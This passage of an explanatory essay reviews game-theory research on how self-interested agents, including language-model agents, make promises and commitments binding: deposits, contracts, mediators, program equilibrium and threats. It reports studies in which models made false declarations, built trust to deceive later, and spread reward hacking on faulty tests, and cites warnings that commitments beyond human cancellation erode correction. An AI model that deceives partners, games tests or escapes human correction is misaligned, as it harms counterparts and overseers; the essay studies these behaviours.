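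Llama did worse when it announced last. Its average fell from 0.82 to 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and from 0.02 to −0.10 among Claude agents. Shi and colleagues suggest that hearing more announcements gave Llama more false information to trust. But every agent saw all the announcements before acting, so announcing last gave Llama more information only when it made its own announcement.

The results for two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents are harder to explain. The table in the appendix shows the Llama agents earning 4.38 each, 2.85 more than the GPT-5.2 agents, but Shi's thesis reports that pairs of Llama agents still did worse. A Llama agent can earn at most 3.2 in a round when all three GPT-5.2 agents order the expensive dish. Either GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in these groups or the table contains a mistake.

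A difference in payoffs doesn't always mean that one agent is exploiting another. In the bar game, a lone Claude agent earned 7.40 a round while the four Llama agents with it earned about 0.04 each. The Llama agents stayed home, as they also did when playing with copies of themselves, so Claude's visits to the bar barely reduced their payoffs. In the diner's dilemma, by contrast, an agent that orders an expensive dish makes everyone else pay part of the bill.

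A test in which Llama played only with copies of itself would not have revealed its losses, whatever caused them. Its agents earned almost the full cooperative payoff in that setting, so a company could easily have concluded that the model was safe to use with others.

### Memory, messages and reputation in other games

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) reports an older experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma without promises. Its opponent was a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection, much like a player using the Grim strategy. But when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round 3.

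GPT-4 may have refused to forgive out of self-interest. When Akata and colleagues told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its behavior is weak evidence about current models. But the effect of one sentence about mistakes suggests that a model's forgiveness can depend heavily on what it is told about its partner.

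*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that language models become less inclined to cooperate when they can see more earlier rounds. Its prompts, unlike those in *When Agents Lie*, told the models that there was a 99 percent chance of another round and that they should maximize their long-run payoff. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a 50 percent chance of another round is enough for two selfish players to sustain cooperation. A longer record may discourage cooperation because it contains more old defections to respond to.

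Messages can make repeated play more cooperative, at least for small models. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) used those four payoffs in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Pairs of agents played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. In half the matches, both agents sent a one-sentence message before each round.

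Agents changed their action between rounds 64 percent of the time without messages and 19 percent of the time with them. With messages, they also chose the cooperative action more often, by 18 to 23 percentage points depending on the game. Much of the improvement came from two models that had been switching actions almost every round, even in a game where cooperating was always the better choice. Messages may therefore have done more to correct a basic weakness in these models' play than to build trust. Lorè and colleagues measured how steadily the agents acted, which doesn't show whether they kept their word.

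A record of honesty can also make a later deception more effective. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models declared an intended action each turn and then chose what to do. Claude and GPT-5.2 matched their declarations 72 to 75 percent of the time, and Gemini 50 percent. Claude's rate was 84 percent at low stakes, so it must have been lower when more was at stake. The paper describes the early honesty as a deliberate way of building trust. The rates alone can't establish that, but the pattern resembles Sobel's model, in which an agent builds credibility and then uses it to deceive. GPT-5.2's consistency made it easy for less honest opponents to exploit.

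*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes another game of conflict, in which agents shared a limited natural environment and could declare whom they would attack next. The agents made false declarations even without permission to lie. Explicit permission mainly led to more bluffing and diversion, and did little to increase direct betrayals. Declarations didn't stop the fighting, but they lowered the risk that the players would die out, so announcements can be useful to a group even when some are false.

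Rule-breaking can also spread from one agent to another, although the evidence is about cheating on tasks, not breaking promises. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents cut the overall cheating rate after three rounds from 30 to 12 percent. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that a way of cheating spread among 100 agents working on mathematics problems, and about a quarter of them responded with audits, boycotts or complaints.

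## What can make a commitment binding between self-interested agents?

A selfish agent keeps its promises for the sake of future dealings only if those dealings are worth enough to it. An agent that may never meet its partner again can still make a promise believable by giving up the option to break it, or by arranging to lose something valuable if it does. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, noticed that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. This right is useful because a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money, since lenders could not force it to repay.

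Another of Schelling's examples is a kidnapper who wants to release his prisoner. The prisoner is willing to promise not to inform the police, but both know that once free he would have good reason to break the promise. Both would be better off if the prisoner could give up his freedom to talk. Schelling suggests that the prisoner might confess to something the kidnapper could use to blackmail him.

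### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 have promised to cooperate, and each has left a deposit of *F* points with a third party, who keeps it if that player defects. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 5 − *F*, compared with 3 for cooperating, so a deposit above 2 makes cooperating the better choice. Against a defector, defecting gains only 1 point before the deposit is lost, so the same deposit is enough to deter it. Each player will therefore cooperate whatever the other does, and neither needs to trust the other.

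The third party also has to find out who defected. If it notices only half of defections, a defector loses *F*/2 on average, and the deposit must be above 4. If it notices one in ten, the deposit must be above 20, which is nearly seven times what a player earns from mutual cooperation and more than many agents could raise.

Mistaken verdicts are a further problem. Let *d* be the chance that a defector loses the deposit and *e* the chance that an honest player does. Defecting then adds only *d* − *e* to the chance of losing it, so the deposit must satisfy

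*F* > 2/(*d* − *e*)

If *d* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.1, the deposit must be above 5, and an honest player loses about 0.5 points a game to mistaken verdicts. If *e* is 0.3, the deposit must be above 10, and an honest player loses about 3 points a game, which cancels the payoff from cooperating. Players would do better defecting without deposits. The third party can prevent this loss by giving forfeited deposits to the other player, since two honest players then receive, on average, as much as they lose. This also removes the third party's motive to invent breaches.

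Deposits can work even when nobody can see the act. Schelling notes that such bargains must depend on something observable, as when a firm pays a salesman for sales because it can't measure effort. In Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game, a die hides B's choice, but everyone can see whether A got any money. Suppose B forfeits *F* dollars whenever A ends up with nothing. B then expects 10 − *F*/6 from Roll and 14 − *F* from Don't Roll, so Roll pays more if *F* is above $4.80. With a deposit just above that, an honest B loses about 80 cents on average to bad luck with the die and keeps about $9.20, well above the $5 B gets if A stays Out.

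Only B needs to put down a deposit in that game, because A has no promise to break. In the prisoner's dilemma, if only one player puts down a deposit, that player will cooperate, and a selfish partner will defect and take 5 points. The two deposits therefore have to take effect together or not at all.

### Contracts that change the payoffs

A contract that takes effect only when everyone signs solves that problem. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) gave such contracts to reinforcement learning agents. One agent proposes payments that depend on what each agent does, and any other agent can veto the proposal. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a defector pays the other player 1.5 points. With the payoffs used here, a payment of 2.5 has the same effect.

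| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Player defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

If both players defect, the payments cancel out. Under the contract, cooperating gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and a selfish player will sign because it would get a payoff of only 1 without the contract.

Payments also allow deals that an exchange of promises alone couldn't. In one of the games, agents earn points by eating apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. A selfish agent would refuse to promise to clean while the others ate, but it would agree if the others paid it for each piece of waste it removed. The contracts between Diplomacy programs only restricted moves, so they couldn't compensate a player like this.

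Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts produced full cooperation in groups of every size. Standard training sometimes failed in the harder games, such as the river and a road where slow cars block an ambulance, apparently because agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to behave under them. The researchers therefore trained agents under randomly chosen contracts first and let them negotiate afterwards. With this method, the agents nearly always did at least as well as a single controller trained to choose everyone's actions. The exception was an apple-picking game with two agents, who had so much room that they barely got in each other's way.

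The paper also proves that if the agents can write any contract they like, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the group the highest possible total. But the result requires one agent to make all the proposals, and that agent takes the entire gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer could demand a signing fee of just under 2 points. The partner would still sign, because it would end up with slightly more than 1 point, compared with 1 without the contract. The proposer would get almost 5. If two or more agents can make proposals, the highest total is no longer guaranteed.

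These agents can't break a contract, because the software adds the payments directly to their rewards. The experiment therefore shows what agents can achieve once the problem of enforcement is solved. The researchers also wrote the possible terms by hand for each game, which avoided most of the gaps that real contracts leave. Schelling mentions a government that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible", a promise that nobody can check. Precise terms can go wrong too. If the agents by the river could also dump waste, an agent paid for each piece it removed could dump some and then be paid to clean it up.

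### Letting somebody else choose

Players can also hand their decisions to a mediator, a third party that acts for them according to a plan they know in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. The table shows one player's payoff.

| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates without delegating | Partner defects without delegating |
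|---|---|---|---|
| **Player delegates** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Player cooperates without delegating** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects without delegating** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating to a shared mediator never gives a player a lower payoff than the alternatives, even if the other player is a stranger, and it gives a higher one if the other player delegates too. The mediator uses no fines or deposits, but it must control the players' moves. If players could take back control at the last moment, they would face the original dilemma again.

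Each player could hire their own agent. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes a divorcing couple who can each choose a flexible or a tough lawyer. Tough lawyers always fight. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and fight everyone else. If the couple's payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, each spouse does at least as well with a flexible lawyer as with any alternative. If both hire flexible lawyers, they settle peacefully.

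A flexible lawyer is a conditional commitment, one that depends on what the other side has committed to. Such commitments can easily contradict each other. Suppose two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. The same problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma if one player commits to copying the other's choice and the other commits to doing the opposite.

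Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other agent's commitment rather than on the action that results from it. A flexible lawyer only has to know what type of lawyer is on the other side. A shop's advertisement has to give a definite price for every advertisement the rival might place, including an identical one.

They prove that two players with a rich enough set of such commitments can reach any outcome that gives each at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. The folk theorem allows the same range of outcomes in repeated games, but here the players meet only once, and either may decline to commit. Like the folk theorem, this result leaves open which outcome the players will reach, since lopsided deals qualify as well as fair ones.

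Conditional commitments can also harm outsiders. Customers can end up paying more when every shop promises to match its competitors' prices, even though the promise looks like a bargain. No shop can win customers by cutting its price, because the others automatically follow. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such promises can make it best for every seller to charge the monopoly price.

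### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs can make conditional commitments without lawyers or newspapers. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, supposes that each player submits a program to a shared computer, and that each program can read the other's code before choosing. Both players submit the following program:

1. Compare the other program's text with this program's text.
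2. If they are identical, cooperate.
3. If they differ in any way, defect.

Two copies of this program cooperate, so each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a game played once. In conversation, saying "I'll cooperate if you will" doesn't bind the speaker, but here the program carries it out. Tennenholtz extends the result to games with any number of players by having the others punish whoever submits a different program.

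The weakness is that the texts have to match exactly. Even if two programmers both want to cooperate, both programs defect if one programmer adds a space or renames a variable, so the players would have to agree on every character beforehand. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call these equilibria "very brittle" and instead study programs that run each other, so that programs that behave alike get the same treatment however they are written.

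If each program runs the other before choosing, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this loop with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations stops after about 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain always cooperates and each earlier one copies that choice, so both players cooperate every time. A program that always defects gets 5 points in the 5 percent of cases where its opponent cooperates without simulating it, and 1 point otherwise. That averages 1.2, well below the 3 points each player gets from mutual cooperation.

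Both approaches assume that the code a player shows is the code that will run. A dishonest player could show one program and run another, so the players still need a computer they both trust. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) mentions program equilibrium as a way for AI assistants to make commitments that others can verify. For assistants built on language models, reading the code would reveal little, because their behavior depends on billions of learned numbers and on private instructions. Running a copy would reveal more, but only if the copy couldn't distinguish a test from the real game.

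### Which arrangements work for language models?

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several of these arrangements with repetition and reputation. They tested six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without extended reasoning (counted as two models). They prompted each model to maximize its own points and had every model play with every other.

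The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which both players choose at the same time, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. The seller who names the lower price earns more, so each wants to undercut the other.

In the sessions with contracts or mediators, each model designed a proposal, and the players then voted on which one to use. A contract took effect only if everyone signed it. In the sessions with repetition, the same players had an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round. In the sessions with reputation, partners changed every round, and models saw either the new partner's recent record or a longer history that also covered the partner's earlier partners.

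The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. (The figures for individual games come from converting the paper's raw payoffs to this scale.)

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
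| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, longer history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Without any arrangement, all the models except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected. Contracts did best overall, but most of their lead over mediators came from the public goods game. In the other three games, contracts averaged 0.78 and mediators 0.77. In the trust game, simply repeating the game did better than either.

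Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts and mediators can sustain full cooperation in theory, and that repetition and the longer history can too if future rounds matter enough. The differences in the table therefore show how well real models use each arrangement. Contracts seem the easiest to use, because one player's good proposal is enough for the whole group, and once a good contract is in force, cooperating has the highest payoff. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a good mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one action was always best and then chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable".

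The researchers also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. Weak players such as GPT-4o became rare, and the scores for contracts, mediators and repetition all rose to at least 0.99. Without an arrangement, the score fell to 0.02. The researchers didn't run this test for reputation. These results suggest that the ranking in the table mostly reflects how well each arrangement works when some players make poor choices. Among capable models, repetition may work as well as a contract, without needing anyone to enforce it.

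Contracts move points between players, so a player who signs a bad one can end up worse off than if everyone had defected. Averages across players hide this risk. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 raw points, although universal defection would have paid 1. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets from full cooperation. Both figures varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

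As in the earlier work with learning programs, the software tracked every action and made every payment automatically. A company whose purchasing agent signed a contract with a supplier's agent would have neither advantage. The results for contracts and mediators are therefore best read as an upper limit on how well they would work in practice, at least for these models. Repetition, by contrast, requires only that players can see what their partners did.

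### Paying for an agreement or punishing afterwards

Drawing up an agreement lowers a player's payoff, and a player could avoid that loss by skipping the agreement and punishing partners who defect. The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and their co-authors, among others, have used evolutionary models to study which of these strategies would spread in a population where people copy whoever gets higher payoffs. A simplified version with the usual payoffs shows what determines the result.

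Suppose a player can spend *c* points to arrange an agreement under which anyone who signs and then defects owes the other player compensation. If the partner refuses to sign, the player spends nothing and both defect. A punisher makes no agreement, always cooperates, and spends *p* points to hurt a partner who defects.

| Partner | Player who arranges agreements | Player who punishes afterwards |
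|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3 − *c* | 3 |
| Habitual defector who won't sign | 1 | −*p* |

Punishing is cheaper with honest partners, because it costs nothing unless somebody defects. Arranging an agreement is better with habitual defectors, because a refusal to sign reveals them before they do any damage. If *q* is the share of habitual defectors, arranging agreements earns more when

*c* < (1 + *p*) × *q*/(1 − *q*)

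If an agent gives up 1 point to punish a partner and a fifth of partners are habitual defectors, an agreement is worth arranging if doing so uses less than 0.5 points. If only one partner in twenty is a habitual defector, arranging it must use less than about 0.1 points.

Some defectors will sign an agreement and then break it. If the compensation is more than 1 + *c*, their victims end up better off than if the defectors had refused to sign. A victim who punishes a defector, by contrast, gets nothing back. The victim also decides whether to punish after the damage is done, so a selfish victim wouldn't bother, whereas an agreement sets the compensation in advance.

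The calculation leaves out selfish partners who adjust to the rules. They will sign and cooperate if the compensation is above 2, and will also cooperate with a punisher if they expect a large enough punishment. The advantage of an agreement is that these partners know the penalty before they choose.

Agreements also have a free-rider problem. A player who signs other people's agreements but never pays to arrange one earns 3, while the player who arranges the agreement earns 3 − *c*, so imitation would favor those who only sign. If too few players arrange agreements, defection becomes profitable again. Splitting the cost between both signatories would remove the free rider's advantage. An outside institution could also reward or punish players, as in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (2024), but it would need funding.

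### When nobody can enforce the deal

Schelling describes how parties can make an agreement hold without an enforcer by making a breach useless. For example, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use can destroy whatever gives it military value, and two firms that agree to stay out of each other's markets can redesign their products so that neither firm's would sell in the other's market.

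Another way to make a commitment binding is to divide the deal into small steps. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first risks a million dollars on the other's honesty. If they take turns paying $10,000, neither ever has more than $10,000 at risk, and each can stop as soon as the other does. This turns a single exchange into a repeated one. Whoever pays last can still keep the final $10,000 once the other has finished paying, but that smaller temptation is easier to resist or to offset with a deposit.

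### The same power makes threats credible

A device that makes a promise binding can usually do the same for a threat. In an example from Schelling, a buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so his threat to walk away is credible. A seller who knows this has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains without lying, by making it worse for himself to pay more.

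The seller has some defenses. She could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, so the buyer needs to bet with someone she can't reach. She could also commit first to a price, such as $19,000. If both commit before hearing from the other, there is no sale, although both wanted one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* compares such contests to two drivers heading toward each other, where one who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. It also warns that assistants that are better at committing themselves may get their way at other people's expense.

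A player can apply the same kind of pressure in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one player can see the partner's move before acting, and binds itself in advance to defect if the partner defects and to cooperate with a probability of only 40 percent if the partner cooperates. The partner expects 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from cooperating and gets 1 from defecting, so a selfish partner cooperates. The committed player then averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. A binding commitment can therefore guarantee that a player does what it announced without making the deal fair.

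*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how credible commitments could do harm when AI agents can make them. Ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, works better if the criminal can credibly promise to unlock them. Victims who pay then get their files back, but attacks become more profitable and so probably more common. Hammond and colleagues also warn that AI-controlled weapons could make complicated threats credible. A commitment can also hurt the agent that makes it, because others can adapt their plans to exploit an agent that will cooperate whatever happens.

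They add that some of these commitments are credible only if no human can cancel them. This gives people a reason to hand decisions to machines and give up the power to correct them. A mistaken commitment would then be as hard to undo as a sound one. The deposit in the prisoner's dilemma is safer in this respect, because a player who finds a good reason to break the promise can still break it and lose the deposit.

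Sometimes people are better off without the power to make a binding promise. Schelling gives the example of the secret ballot. Voters can't reliably sell their votes, because no buyer can check how they voted. For the same reason, nobody can effectively threaten them into voting a particular way.
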